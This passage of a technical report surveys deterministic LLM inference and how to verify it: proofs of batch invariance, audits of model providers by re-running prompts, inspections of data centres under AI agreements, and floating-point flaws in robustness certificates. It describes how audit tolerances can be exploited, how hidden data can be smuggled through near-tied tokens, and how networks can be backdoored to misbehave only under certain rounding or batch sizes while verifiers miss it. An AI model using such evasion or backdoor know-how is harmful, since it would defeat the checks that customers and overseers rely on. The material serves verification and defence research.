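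Attention needs a further argument because two correct calls can do different amounts of work for the same token. Suppose the kernel processes new tokens in groups of 128 and earlier tokens in tiles of 64. In decode, the 51st token needs one tile. In a long prefill, it shares a group with the 128th token, so the kernel processes two tiles, and the second is fully masked for the 51st token.

Vosti's kernel checks for this case and copies the token's running maximum and sums unchanged. The verifier can then prove that the extra tile has no effect and leave it out of the pairing. vLLM's Triton kernel has no such guarantee, so hidden tiles can change its rounding.

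### What the proof takes on trust

| Trusted part | How an error there could break determinism |
|---|---|
| Link between the two proofs | The engine could rely on a guarantee that no kernel gives |
| Kernel verifier | It could accept a kernel whose result depends on the batch |
| Compiler | It could change the order of operations |
| GPU | It could treat rows of the same tile differently |
| Finite values in attention | A hidden token could affect the result |

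Verus checks that the engine calls the kernels correctly, but it assumes the kernels satisfy their contracts without examining them. Verus' *Calling unverified code from verified code* warns that wrong specifications of this kind can undermine the tool's guarantees. Verus itself could also be wrong. Hance and colleagues proved that a large subset of its rules is sound, but they did not verify the program that applies them.

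The proof assumes position invariance within a tile, meaning that the GPU performs the same arithmetic on a row wherever it is in the tile. The example depends on this because a token is in row 5 of its tile in one call and in row 0 in the other. The assumption is easy to overlook, and only tests support it.

The assumption about finite values is needed because the kernel excludes hidden tokens from attention by giving them a weight of zero. Zero times any finite number is zero, but zero times infinity is "not a number" in floating-point arithmetic, and adding that to a sum makes the whole sum "not a number". Vosti doesn't check for infinite values while it runs.

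Steps below the Triton source can also change the bits. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, point out that the GPU maker's assembler may reorder additions when its rules classify this as safe. Sometimes the driver runs this step when the program loads, so a driver update can change the results of an unchanged program. An operator who relies on Vosti's guarantee would therefore have to include the driver in the configuration W.

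Yang and colleagues built a checker that works closer to the hardware, on assembly code, and tests whether two compiled kernels add in the same order. They ran it on 51,152 compiled configurations, and every pair it marked as equal returned the same bytes. However, it can also mark kernels as different when their outputs match. It sorted the variants of one attention kernel into 2,655 groups, although their outputs fell into only 266. It can't simply replace Vosti's verifier, because it compares different kernels rather than two calls of one kernel, and its results still depend on the assembler being correct.

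A kernel that adds numbers in a fixed order can still read a number too early. Recent GPUs move data and compute at the same time, so a kernel must wait at the right points. *SentryWard* (Wu, Vennam and colleagues, 2026) describes an attention kernel that passed all 1,534 of its tests. With a delay added before one of its reads, the kernel gave wrong outputs in 637 of them.

Their tool checks whether a kernel's waits are sufficient under every possible timing. If a kernel passes, every read returns the same value however the hardware schedules the work. The tool verified 105 of 189 kernel configurations and flagged 64 for possible faults, some of which developers have confirmed in vLLM and in a matrix multiplication from Triton 3.8. Vosti's proof assumes that reads are consistent in this way, but the study did not include Vosti's kernels.

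### Repeatable but wrong

A proof of determinism doesn't rule out repeatable mistakes, and Yang and colleagues found one in cuBLAS. If two matrices contain only ones, each entry of their matrix product should equal K, the length of the dimension they share. For some shapes with K = 8,648, the library returned 8,640 because its split-K method left out the last eight multiplications.

Vu and Tan (*Racer*, 2026) check a kernel's correctness by running it on symbols instead of numbers. Each output becomes an algebraic formula, which their tool compares with the formula from a reference program. They found 82 bugs in 2,408 kernels. In one, a normalization kernel added a small constant that it should have subtracted, and the resulting error was small enough to fall within the rounding error that ordinary tests allow.

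Their method uses exact arithmetic, in which the order of addition doesn't affect the result, so it would accept a correct kernel that isn't batch-invariant. Vosti's verifier would accept an incorrect kernel as long as it was batch-invariant. A provider that wanted to guarantee both correctness and batch invariance would need both kinds of proof.

### Size, speed and scope

| Part of Vosti | Lines of program | Lines of specification | Lines of proof | Time to verify |
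|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine | 14,043 | 876 | 64,952 | 52.9 seconds |
| Kernels | 3,028 | 500 | 0 | 17.3 seconds per configuration |
| Kernel verifier | 17,182 | 0 | 0 | not verified |

The engine needed more than four lines of proof for each line of program. A reader who trusts the tools can skip the proof but still has to read the specification. Only 168 of the specification's 876 lines define determinism, and the other 708 are contracts for outside operations such as kernels and GPU calls. The kernels needed no handwritten proof because the verifier proves them automatically, but the verifier is larger than the engine and nobody has verified it. Verification is quick enough to repeat after every code change, at least on the researchers' 64-core machine.

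The researchers also ran the four kinds of test on Vosti, using seven Llama and Gemma models with up to 31 billion parameters. All 5,488 comparisons matched. The tests also exercise the compiler and the GPU, which the proof assumes work correctly.

The proof adds no time when the server is running, but it limits the choice of kernels. The verifier accepts only part of Triton, which excludes some of the fast kernels that SGLang uses, such as FA3 and DeepGEMM. On an H200 GPU with four requests at a time, Vosti's decode throughput was 1.36 to 3.19 times that of vLLM's batch-invariant mode. Its prefill was slower than both vLLM's and SGLang's. The researchers attribute this partly to Vosti's smaller tiles, which favor decode.

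In simulated agent sessions, Vosti ran 1.14 to 2.20 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but it was slower than SGLang's deterministic mode and the default modes of both systems. Decode took more than 90% of Vosti's time in these sessions, so a workload with long prompts and short answers would suit it less.

Vosti also fixes the tile sizes for each weight matrix, whatever the load, which is stricter than determinism requires. According to Yang and colleagues, tile sizes in an ordinary matrix multiplication can change without affecting the order of addition, as long as the GPU instruction stays the same. *Vosti* leaves to future work the proofs that would let the engine switch between equivalent kernels, as DeepSeek does.

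The proof covers only a single GPU and doesn't extend to mixture-of-experts models, so it excludes most of the leading open-weight models. Yang and colleagues took their test shapes from 16 models that were among the most popular on a large public repository, and 14 of them are mixture-of-experts models. To cover these models, the proof would have to show that other requests can't affect which experts a token goes to, and that each token's result returns to the right place after the server regroups tokens by expert. For several GPUs, the contracts would also have to cover the order in which the GPUs combine their partial sums.

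## What can an auditor establish by re-running a model?

A customer who pays to use a particular model sees only the text that comes back. The provider may have run that model correctly, run it with a fault in the serving software, or run a cheaper model instead. An auditor who has the prompt and the answer can try to find out which happened by re-running the prompt on the model the customer paid for.

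Faults alone are reason enough to check a provider's outputs. Anthropic's 2025 serving bug put stray characters into answers and obvious syntax errors into code, yet went unnoticed for weeks. Karvonen and colleagues also cite Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that many providers host. Some providers' versions were only 61 to 72% similar to a reference version in how they called software tools. Neither case may have involved cheating, but providers have a motive to cheat because a smaller or more compressed model costs less to run.

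If the re-run gives a different answer, the cause could be a fault, a substitution or harmless rounding. The auditor therefore has to decide how large a difference to accept.

### Demanding the same bits

The strictest rule excuses no difference at all. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, from June 2026, argues that ordinary servers can already meet it without batch-invariant kernels, as long as the provider records five things:

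1. The type of GPU.
2. The exact weights, in the number format that the server uses.
3. How the server divides the model among GPUs, in prefill and in decode.
4. The versions of the software, and any custom kernels.
5. The batch size at every forward pass.

The first four rarely change. The fifth is one whole number per step, though a server that mixes prefill and decode in the same batch must also record each request's phase and length. The auditor also needs the seed and sampling settings to get from logits to tokens. The auditor doesn't need other customers' prompts, because the text of neighbouring requests never affected the results in the paper's tests.

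The tests used Hugging Face Transformers and unmodified vLLM. The outputs matched bit for bit, even between A100 GPUs rented from two different cloud companies. Some models with integer weights, including Kimi-K2-Thinking, gave different results when re-run because of atomic adds. Kimi-K2-Thinking is a reasoning version of Kimi K2, the model that some providers had served poorly.

Under this rule, a provider can't substitute a model and blame rounding. The output bits also help an auditor check the records, since a false statement about the GPU or the batch size will often cause a mismatch. But for prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, prefill gave the same bits at every batch size tested, so an auditor could not have detected a hidden extra request from the output. Batch-invariant kernels remove this evidence at every prompt length. An auditor looking for hidden work may therefore prefer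 a server whose answers depend on the batch, although most customers want answers that don't.

If a re-run matches the recorded answer, the auditor knows that the recorded model, input and seed produce that answer, but not that the provider ran the model only once. A provider that chooses its own seeds can try many and return the answer it likes best, which will still pass the audit. The customer should therefore choose the seed, or both sides should agree on it in advance.

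### How many answers must the auditor check?

An auditor can check a random sample. If a fraction p of the records is false, the chance that k random checks include at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If one record in a thousand is false and an auditor checks 3,200 at random, the chance of checking at least one false record is 96%. The total number of records doesn't matter, as long as it is much larger than the number checked.

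That example, from *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, gets its 3,200 checks from 50 batches of 64 requests. If the false records are concentrated in a few batches, the auditor has effectively made only 50 independent checks, and the chance of finding a false record drops to about 5%. Drawing each request from a different batch would solve this, but on a GPU the auditor would have to run a full-sized batch for every request checked.

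An auditor who doesn't own the right type of GPU could use the paper's program, which reproduces a GPU's rounding on a CPU. It covers the whole forward pass of a model with four billion parameters, whereas Hawkeye covers only matrix multiplication. In an attention layer processing 4,000 tokens, 71 million intermediate values all matched the GPU's.

Emulating a GPU on CPUs is slow. The paper estimates that three server CPUs could do the arithmetic for a sample of 3,200 requests a day to a large model, but that imitating the GPU's order of addition would take at least ten times as many, and possibly far more. At the speed of the simulator by Badash and colleagues, the same sample would need more than 13,000 Apple M4 Pro processors. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, quote an expert who estimated that emulating AI chips costs around 10,000 times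 as much as using them. For anything beyond occasional checks, an auditor would probably want the same GPUs as the provider.

### Settling a dispute between two providers

A customer without GPUs can send the same job to two providers and compare the results. If the results differ, someone has to find out which is wrong. Verde, the system by Arun and colleagues, lets the customer or another referee do this with about a hundredth of the computing resources the model needs.

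The method works because if two runs start from the same state and end in different ones, there must be a first operation where they had the same inputs but got different outputs. Arun and colleagues describe the search for this operation mainly for training, but the same procedure works for inference.

Suppose providers A and B both receive "The sky looks", with greedy decoding. A returns "blue and clear", and B returns "blue and bright".

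1. Each provider sends the referee a hash of its work for each generated token. The hashes match for the first two tokens and differ for the third.
2. Each provider sends a hash for every operation in the third step, in an agreed order. The first 211 match, and number 212 differs.
3. Each provider reveals its record of operation 212, which gives the type of operation, the sources of its inputs, and hashes of its inputs and outputs.
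4. The referee compares the two records and decides who is wrong.

If the two providers' records name different operations, the referee checks the model's structure. If the inputs differ, the referee traces the disputed input back to a stored weight or to an earlier operation that both providers have already agreed on. The referee has to compute something only when the outputs alone differ, and then it computes just that one operation. The hash for each step is built from the hashes of its operations, so a provider can't change its record partway through the dispute.

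Verde guarantees the right answer if at least one provider is honest, but two providers that collude on the same wrong answer will never trigger a dispute. The customer also pays for the job at least twice. The procedure needs bitwise equality across the machines involved, because otherwise an honest provider could lose a dispute for using a different GPU. Arun and colleagues built RepOps to provide that equality.

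### Scoring near misses

Karvonen and colleagues expect that auditors often won't be able to match a provider's hardware and software. Their method, Token-DiFR (Token-Divergence-From-Reference), measures how far each of the provider's tokens was from being the auditor's own choice. The auditor runs the prompt and the finished answer through a trusted copy of the model in one prefill pass to get logits for every position, then adds the sampling noise from the shared seed to those logits.

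The table shows the token position after "The sky looks", with invented numbers and a temperature of 1. The score is the highest total minus the total of the token the provider chose.

| Token | Auditor's logit | Shared noise | Total | Score if the provider chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "blue" | 2.00 | 0.30 | 2.30 | 0 |
| "clear" | 1.50 | 0.79 | 2.29 | 0.01 |
| "grey" | 0.50 | −0.40 | 0.10 | 2.20 |

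The auditor would have chosen "blue". If the provider chose "clear", rounding is a good explanation, because the totals for "blue" and "clear" are almost equal, but it is a poor explanation for "grey". Without the seed, the auditor would know only that "grey" should come up about 12% of the time, so seeing it once would prove very little.

This is the main advantage over methods that check only whether the answers look statistically right. One such method measures how probable the provider's tokens are on average under the true model. Karvonen and colleagues showed that a provider can defeat this check by serving a compressed model and adjusting the temperature until the average comes out right, but Token-DiFR still detected the compression.

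A single token is rarely conclusive, so the auditor caps extreme scores, averages over many tokens and compares the result with the averages from honest runs. Karvonen and colleagues report that over 98% of tokens match between honest providers and auditors, and that the method detects 4-bit weights within 300 tokens. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, 300 tokens from the 4-bit version scored higher than 300 tokens from honest runs in 99.93% of random pairings.

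### What different hardware hides

The 98% figure doesn't hold for every honest setup. In the next table, the auditor ran Qwen3-30B-A3B with vLLM on a single H200 GPU, and the provider's setup varied.

| Provider's setup | As advertised? | Tokens that matched |
|---|---|---|
| Same GPU type and software | Yes | almost 100% |
| Four H200 GPUs | Yes | 98% |
| One A100 GPU | Yes | 97% |
| One H200 GPU, Hugging Face software | Yes | 95% |
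| 8-bit weights | No | 97% |
| 8-bit KV cache | No | 96% |
| 4-bit weights | No | 93% |
| Wrong seed | No | 85% |

Even the wrong seed left 85% of tokens unchanged, because at most positions one token is so likely that the noise makes no difference. Nearly all the evidence comes from the few positions where more than one token was plausible.

The honest provider with the Hugging Face software matched less often than the providers with 8-bit weights or an 8-bit cache. Its average score before capping was slightly worse than even the 4-bit model's. Karvonen and colleagues therefore left this setup out of the honest runs behind their main results. They argue that users must decide whether a difference of that size counts as noise. That is reasonable, but an auditor then has to know a fair amount about a provider's software to interpret a score.

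Mixing GPU types also made smaller changes harder to detect. When the honest runs included A100s and multi-GPU servers, even 10,000 tokens weren't enough to reliably detect that the provider had raised the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. The standard score also didn't detect a simulated bug that picked randomly between the top two tokens 1% of the time, although a version that counts only the largest deviations did. When the provider's hardware and software matched the auditor's, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect every change tested.

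At temperature zero the method needs no seed, so outsiders can use it on public services. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts to each of five services that host Llama 3.1 8B. Groq's score was close to that of the 16-bit reference, and SiliconFlow's was close to that of an 8-bit version, which is what it advertised. The other three diverged more, but at least two of them used an older prompt template with a different system prompt. Their models received different input, so a high score doesn't show that the provider degraded the model. A dishonest provider could still get a low score by running the true model only for requests at temperature zero.

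### Fingerprints of the model's internal values

When the auditor's and provider's runs produce the same token, the auditor learns almost nothing about how close the underlying activations were. Activation-DiFR, also by Karvonen and colleagues, compares the activations directly.

Let a be the provider's internal vector for a token, with at least 4,096 coordinates in a modern model, and â the auditor's. Both sides use a shared seed to generate the same random matrix P, which has only a few rows. The provider sends the short vector Pa, and the auditor computes the distance

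d = ‖Pa − Pâ‖.

Random projections of this kind roughly preserve distances, so a few numbers can represent thousands. With the fingerprints, two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights about as reliably as Token-DiFR did with 300. On matching hardware, they added less than one byte per token.

But fingerprints can't check the sampling step. A provider could write any text, then run the true model over it and send genuine fingerprints. These would show what the model computes when it reads the text, not that the model wrote it. Karvonen and colleagues argue that a provider gains nothing this way, because it still has to run the true model. But reading a finished text is prefill, which is several times faster than decode, so a provider might still save money by writing its answers with a much smaller model. Adding Token-DiFR, which checks the choice of tokens, would close this gap.

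Both methods require the model's weights. Outsiders can use these methods on open-weight models. The developer of a closed model can use them to check its own servers, but its customers can't.

### Proof without access to the weights

In principle, the provider of a closed model can use a zero-knowledge proof to show customers that a particular set of weights turns a given input into a given output, without revealing the weights. The auditor checks this short proof instead of re-running the model.

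Producing the proof is extremely slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite systems from 2024 and 2025, one of which needed 2,646 seconds per token for a model with seven billion parameters. Another needed 803 seconds to prove one forward pass of a model with 13 billion. At that rate, a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days if every token needed a separate proof. A single proof of a prefill pass over the finished answer might be enough and take much less time, but it would still be far too slow for routine use. Arun and colleagues estimate that proving a computation takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running it.

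Proofs of this kind also require determinism, because they apply only to computations with one correct result. According to *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026), existing systems therefore use integer arithmetic. The proof then covers an integer version of the model, but most providers serve a floating-point version, which can give a different answer.

Guo and colleagues reduce the work by proving a weaker claim, and only rarely. The provider first publishes a commitment to the full-precision weights, a short code that fixes them without revealing them. With each answer, it sends a similar commitment to the logits behind that answer. The auditor poses as an ordinary customer and asks for a proof only after receiving the answer, when it is too late for the provider to treat the request differently. The provider must then prove how far its logits were from those of the full-precision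 model, given the same tokens.

The measure is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. The table shows how often it exceeded 0.1.

| Model | Honest 16-bit version | 8-bit version | Smaller model in its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.017% | 1.7% | 11% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.17% | 4.8% | 28% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.074% | 5.5% | not tested |
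| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.0066% | 1.6% | not tested |

An audit flags a request if too many of its tokens exceed a threshold. To keep false alarms rare, Guo and colleagues set the rule so strictly that it flagged only 1.3 to 10.3% of answers generated at 8-bit precision, though it flagged 42 to 99% of answers from a smaller model. A low detection rate per request is acceptable over many audits. If a provider cheats on 10% of requests and each audit of a dishonest answer has a 1% chance of detecting it, 3,000 audits have a 95% chance of catching the provider at least once.

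In practice the auditor must tolerate a few false alarms. Guo and colleagues suggest running 3,000 audits a day and rejecting a provider only if it gets four or more flags that day. A provider that cheats on 10% of requests would then fail on about 35% of days, so it would almost certainly be caught within a month. But their analysis assumes cheating on at least 10% of requests. At 1%, the provider would fail on about one day in 4,000. Pooling a month's audits would help, because this provider would collect around nine flags and an honest one probably no more than one or two. The estimate for honest providers is uncertain, since Guo and colleagues extrapolated a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 from a few thousand requests.

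Recording the logits reduced throughput by at most 1%. The proofs took 400 to 900 times as long as ordinary inference, which is practical for a few thousand requests out of billions. The prototype ran the check inside TDX, an Intel technology that isolates a program and certifies which code ran, instead of using zero-knowledge proofs. This version therefore requires trust in Intel's processors, although Guo and colleagues describe their system as free of trusted hardware. Purely cryptographic proofs would be slower still.

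### Room inside the tolerance

Any audit that accepts near matches also accepts some deliberate deviations. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that an auditor could set the tolerance by measuring how much an 8-bit cache changes the scores. A provider could then pass while using an 8-bit cache, or any other shortcut that changes the scores no more than that. Checking more answers wouldn't help, because the auditor treats differences of that size as noise.

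When two tokens are nearly tied, a tolerance also lets the provider choose either one, for example to hide information in the text. According to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, statistical checks can limit how much information leaves a data center this way, but can't reduce it to zero. The tolerance could also help conceal changes to the serving software that make room for undeclared work. Requiring an exact match removes this freedom because only one output passes.

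A tolerance for small numerical differences is probably good enough for most commercial audits. A company that wants to save money gains little from choosing between near-tied tokens, and the changes that would save it the most, such as running a much smaller model, are the easiest to detect. A tolerance is much harder to rely on when auditing a government that is willing to spend heavily to hide a small amount of activity.

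### Audits between states

Governments that agree to limit AI development would want to check each other's data centers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a scheme in which each data center keeps a register of what its chips have done. Inspectors re-run part of the declared work to check the register's accuracy. The data center must then show that the remaining chip-hours aren't enough for a violation, such as a forbidden training run.

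Baker and colleagues list six obstacles to repeating inference exactly and consider all of them solvable. This report has already covered deliberate randomness, expert routing that depends on the batch, and the order of rounding. The other three are inconsistent rounding rules, rare hardware faults, and overflow, which happens when a result is too large for its number format. Suppose a format holds whole numbers from −128 to 127 and replaces anything larger with 127. Adding 127, 50 and −50 from left to right gives 77, but adding the last two first gives 127. So even integer sums can depend on the order of addition when a format handles overflow this way.

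Baker and colleagues regard switching to integers as the simplest solution to the rounding problem. The later tests on unmodified servers suggest that this is often unnecessary if the data center keeps the right records.

A matching re-run proves less in this setting than in a commercial audit. The declared program might be deceptive, for example by sending safety-related questions to a safer model. Re-running it would reproduce the deception, so inspectors would also have to examine the code. A match also doesn't show how much computing the data center did. A state could declare the same job twice, or declare extra operations that it never performed, and use the spare chip time for something else. Baker and colleagues therefore combine re-runs with checks for duplicates and with physical measurements such as power use. They also propose independent sources of evidence, including whistleblowers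 and national intelligence agencies.

Confidentiality may be the most difficult problem. To re-run a model, inspectors need its weights, its code and its users' prompts, which few governments would give to a rival. Baker and colleagues propose a "trusted cluster", a small data center for inspections. The inspectors supply, guard and operate the chips, so they can trust the results. The inspected state supervises the work and controls everything that leaves the building, so it can limit the output to little more than a verdict. Testing for an exact match suits this arrangement because the result is a yes or no. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order", and expect most of the verification methods they review to need years of research before they can be used.

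The data center has to store the prompts before anyone knows which ones the inspectors will choose, and some may contain medical records or classified information. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping the prompts for only a few days, storing them in their owners' country, or letting large customers keep their own logs. The data center could also store only a small random sample, which the inspectors choose from a list of hashes without seeing the data.

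Exact reproducibility would make such a sample harder to manipulate. If the data center selected the records itself, using a rule based on their hashes, it could make tiny changes to the logits until the rule selected a record it wanted in the sample. An auditor who allowed small differences might mistake those changes for rounding error, but an exact re-run would expose them. Storing the records would add only about 0.01% to the cost of inference. The larger obstacle is that some AI companies promise certain customers that they will keep no data, which leaves an auditor nothing to re-run for those customers.

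## Does a proof about a network hold for the network that is deployed?

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a property holds for every input in a region, including untested inputs. The property is usually robustness. A network is robust at an image x, for a distance ε, if it gives every image within ε of x the same label as x. With ε = 0.1, all the pixels may change at once, each by up to a tenth of the range from black to white.

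Verifiers usually work with the margin, which is the score of the predicted label minus the highest score among the other labels. Suppose a tiny network computes the margin as 2a − b from two pixels, a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, and each pixel may change by up to 0.1. Then a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, so the margin lies between 0.5 and 1.1. Because the margin is always positive, the label can't change. Interval bound propagation computes ranges like these for each layer of a network in turn. Other verifiers track more precise shapes than ranges, or use an optimization solver.

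Most of these proofs are about a network that computes with exact real numbers. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, names Marabou, NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN among the verifiers that assume this. The deployed program rounds, and it adds numbers in an order that the proof doesn't cover. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic doesn't help, because the proof would still be about a network that doesn't round.

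### Images that break a certificate

Jia and Rinard (2020) gave an early demonstration in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* by attacking MIPVerify, a verifier that should either prove robustness or return a counterexample. Their networks classified handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10).

Rounding can change a label only if the margin is tiny, so they needed images that the verifier only just accepts. They found them in three steps:

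1. Darken an image until a further change in brightness of less than one part in ten million would make the verifier reject it.
2. Use the verifier to find the image within ε that has the smallest margin.
3. Make tiny random changes to patches of that image, without leaving the permitted region, and keep those that lower the margin in the deployed program. Stop when the label changes.

Jia and Rinard tried this on 32 images from each dataset and on five ways of computing the network's convolution layers, two on a CPU and three on a GPU. They found a counterexample in 82 of the 320 cases, 32 of them with the Winograd method, which is fast but has larger rounding errors.

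Jia and Rinard reject the remedy of verifying robustness for ε = 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999, because nothing guarantees that a margin that small is enough, especially if an attacker designed the network. They also built a network that CROWN wrongly certified as robust, even though CROWN uses looser bounds and had not certified any of the darkened digits.

### Networks that detect where they are running

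Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish theoretical from practical soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its claims hold for the full-precision network, and practically sound if they hold for every output the deployed network can produce.

To show how a deployed network can differ from the verified one, researchers hid backdoors in a digit classifier. The altered network gives wrong labels when it runs with a particular number format or order of addition. The attack affects nearly every image, but the attacker must control the weights.

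Each backdoor contains a sum of fixed numbers whose total depends on rounding. In the table, N is the value at which adding 1 stops having any effect (2²⁴ in FP32 and 2⁵³ in FP64, the 64-bit format). The last column shows how many of the ten verifier setups detected the backdoor.

| Network | Sum | Total from left to right | Trigger | Setups that noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | N + 1 − N | 0, or 1 in a more precise format | A format other than the verifier's | 0 |
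| Order1 | N in four parts, + 1, − N in four parts, all repeated 15 times | 0 | Any other total | 10 |
| Order2 | 512 terms of 1/256, + N − N | 2 | A total of 0 | 4 |
| Order3 | 512 ones, + N − N | 512 | A total of 0 | 0 |

If a program adds N before the ones in Order3, each 1 is lost as it is added, and the total is 0. MIPVerify, MN-BaB, GCP-CROWN and all three setups of β-CROWN missed both Order2 and Order3. DeepPoly, DeepZ and two tools based on them caught Order2. Szász and colleagues attribute this to luck, since they prove that these methods can miss such cases.

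They also ran the networks with two software libraries, PyTorch and Flux. The next table shows the accuracy of Order1.

| Software and processor | One image at a time | Batches of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, CPU | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| PyTorch, GPU | 0.11% | 98.11% |
| Flux, CPU | 98.11% | 0.11% |
| Flux, GPU | 0.11% | 98.11% |

In three of the four rows, changing the batch size was enough to switch the backdoor on or off. Szász and colleagues describe deployment as often stochastic, but changing the batch size has this effect even without randomness. On a server with varying batch sizes, such a network could be accurate or useless depending on how busy the server was.

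The evidence from Order3 is weaker. Its backdoor stayed inactive in all eight environments, so the verifiers' failure shows that they don't cover every possible order, but not that they were wrong about any observed deployment.

### Cover every order, or fix one

A small example shows what a proof would need. Suppose a network computes its margin in FP32 as the sum of 1, 1, 2²⁴, −2²⁴ and −1. The exact total is 1, so a proof in real arithmetic accepts the label. The table compares two orders of addition, and its last column gives the range a verifier computes by adding in the same order and rounding the lower end down and the upper end up at every step.

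| Order of addition | Running totals | Computed margin | Verifier's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 + 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ − 1 | 2, 2²⁴ + 2, 2, 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 2²⁴ + 1 + 1 − 2²⁴ − 1 | 2²⁴, 2²⁴, 0, −1 | −1 | −1 to 3 |

Each range contains the margin computed in the same order, and Szász and colleagues prove that this always holds. But the range in the first row does not contain the margin in the second. Every step in the first row happens to be exact, so the verifier adds no allowance for rounding. Order3 makes verifiers give wrong results in the same way.

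The proof has to cover every order in which the server may add the numbers. With thousands of numbers, there are too many orders to check one by one. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order with the lowest total is NP-hard, and they show that adding the numbers from largest to smallest doesn't always find it.

A cruder method is to bound the error of all orders at once. For n numbers, the rounding error is at most

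γ · (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|), with γ = (n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u),

where u is the largest relative error of a single rounding, 2⁻²⁴ in FP32. *TAO* (2025) derives this bound for addition from left to right, and Murray notes that a bound of this type holds in any order. In the example it comes to about 8, so the verifier can't rule out a negative margin and has to withhold its approval.

Most sums don't contain huge numbers that cancel. For 4,096 numbers whose absolute values add up to 30, the bound with an FP32 running total is about 0.007, so rounding in this sum can't overturn a margin larger than that, whatever the order. With a BF16 running total, (n − 1)u would be about 16, and the formula works only when that value is below 1. Kernels that keep their running totals in FP32 are therefore much easier to reason about.

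Alternatively, the server can fix one order of operations and the proof can model it. Szász and colleagues expect practically sound verifiers to need strong assumptions of this kind. They think bound propagation would be sound for a deterministic deployment if it used the deployment's actual order of operations, precision and rounding rules. The bound for all orders proves nothing here, but a verifier could prove a margin of exactly 1 if the server always used the first row.

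Determinism alone doesn't make a proof about a network hold for the deployed network, because a server that always used the second row would choose the wrong label every time. A proof that a server is deterministic, such as the one in *Vosti*, rules out switching between the rows, but a robustness proof must still follow the row the server uses.

The order of the additions doesn't matter if nothing is rounded until the end. *CertiSum* (2026), a paper on making training reproducible, describes exact accumulation, which uses a running total wide enough to avoid rounding along the way. The margin in the example would then be 1 in every order. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting weights and intermediate values to multiples of fixed step sizes. Every exact sum is then a multiple of some known number s. If the rounding error is always below s/2, rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple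 of s recovers the exact sum. A proof in exact arithmetic about the restricted network would then hold for the deployed program too.

### False certificates without any variation

Murray found that a verifier issued false certificates for a program that always added numbers in the same order, ran on a single CPU thread and rounded each operation separately. The verifier, by Tobler, Syeda and Murray, computes in exact arithmetic and has itself been formally verified.

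For three ordinarily trained networks, Murray found false certificates only at distances of about two millionths or less. At the standard distances, between 0.141 and 0.3, a search starting from the test images found none.

Murray then altered the digit classifier by adding 1,000,000 to every neuron in its last hidden layer and subtracting the effect in the output layer. The two changes almost cancel in exact arithmetic, but in FP32 the large numbers made rounding errors about a million times larger than before. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the verifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of those, Murray found another image within the permitted distance that the network labelled differently. After similar changes to the other two networks, Murray found 204 and 370 false certificates, and a more thorough search might find more.

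Rounding is probably a minor worry for an ordinary network at the usual distances. It becomes a serious one when the weights come from someone with a reason to cheat, and a proof in real arithmetic doesn't show which case applies.

### What it costs to account for rounding

Murray's own verifier adds an allowance for rounding. It uses a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how much the margin can change per unit of change in the input. In exact arithmetic, an image is robust if its margin exceeds Lε. Murray instead requires

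margin − Lε − E > 0,

where E bounds the rounding error in two runs, one on the original image and one on the altered image. If the margin is 0.50 and Lε is 0.36, the verifier certifies the image only if E is below 0.14. To calculate E, it goes through the network layer by layer, since each layer can magnify the error it receives and also adds its own.

The table shows the share of test images certified. For the last column, Murray also ran each network in FP64 to measure part of the error instead of assuming its worst case.

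| Dataset | Exact arithmetic | FP32, worst-case error | FP32, partly measured error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 83.7% | 82.2% | 83.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.1% | 18.9% | 33.0% |

The verifier takes milliseconds per image and rejected every false certificate Murray gave it from the earlier experiments, but it certified nothing in FP16. It handles only simple networks much smaller than language models, and the theory doesn't cover the fused operations and hardware-specific kernels that modern servers rely on.

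Murray classifies DeepPoly and DeepZ as sound for floating-point execution, yet both missed Order3. Both findings can be true if the tools account for rounding in the order of operations they assume, but not in every other order. Szász and colleagues prove that the extra error terms in DeepZ don't always cover other orders.

Another approach is to verify the program code itself, including its rounding. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) give an example of an error this can catch in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*. The function x/(|x| + 1) never decreases as x grows, but in FP32 it gives 0.9375 at x = 15 and slightly less at x = 15.000003. The researchers also tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 small programs containing neural network code. On average, the tools gave the right verdict on 11% of the programs and the wrong one on 3%, and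 they couldn't reliably handle more than one layer at a time.

Theoretical results suggest that rounding doesn't rule out provable robustness. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) shows that for any robust classifier on floating-point inputs, there is a floating-point network that gives identical answers and that interval analysis can prove robust. The proof assumes that the network adds numbers from left to right. *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the underlying result, that floating-point networks can represent any function exactly, also holds for other orders of addition. Neither result provides a way to train a useful network of this kind.

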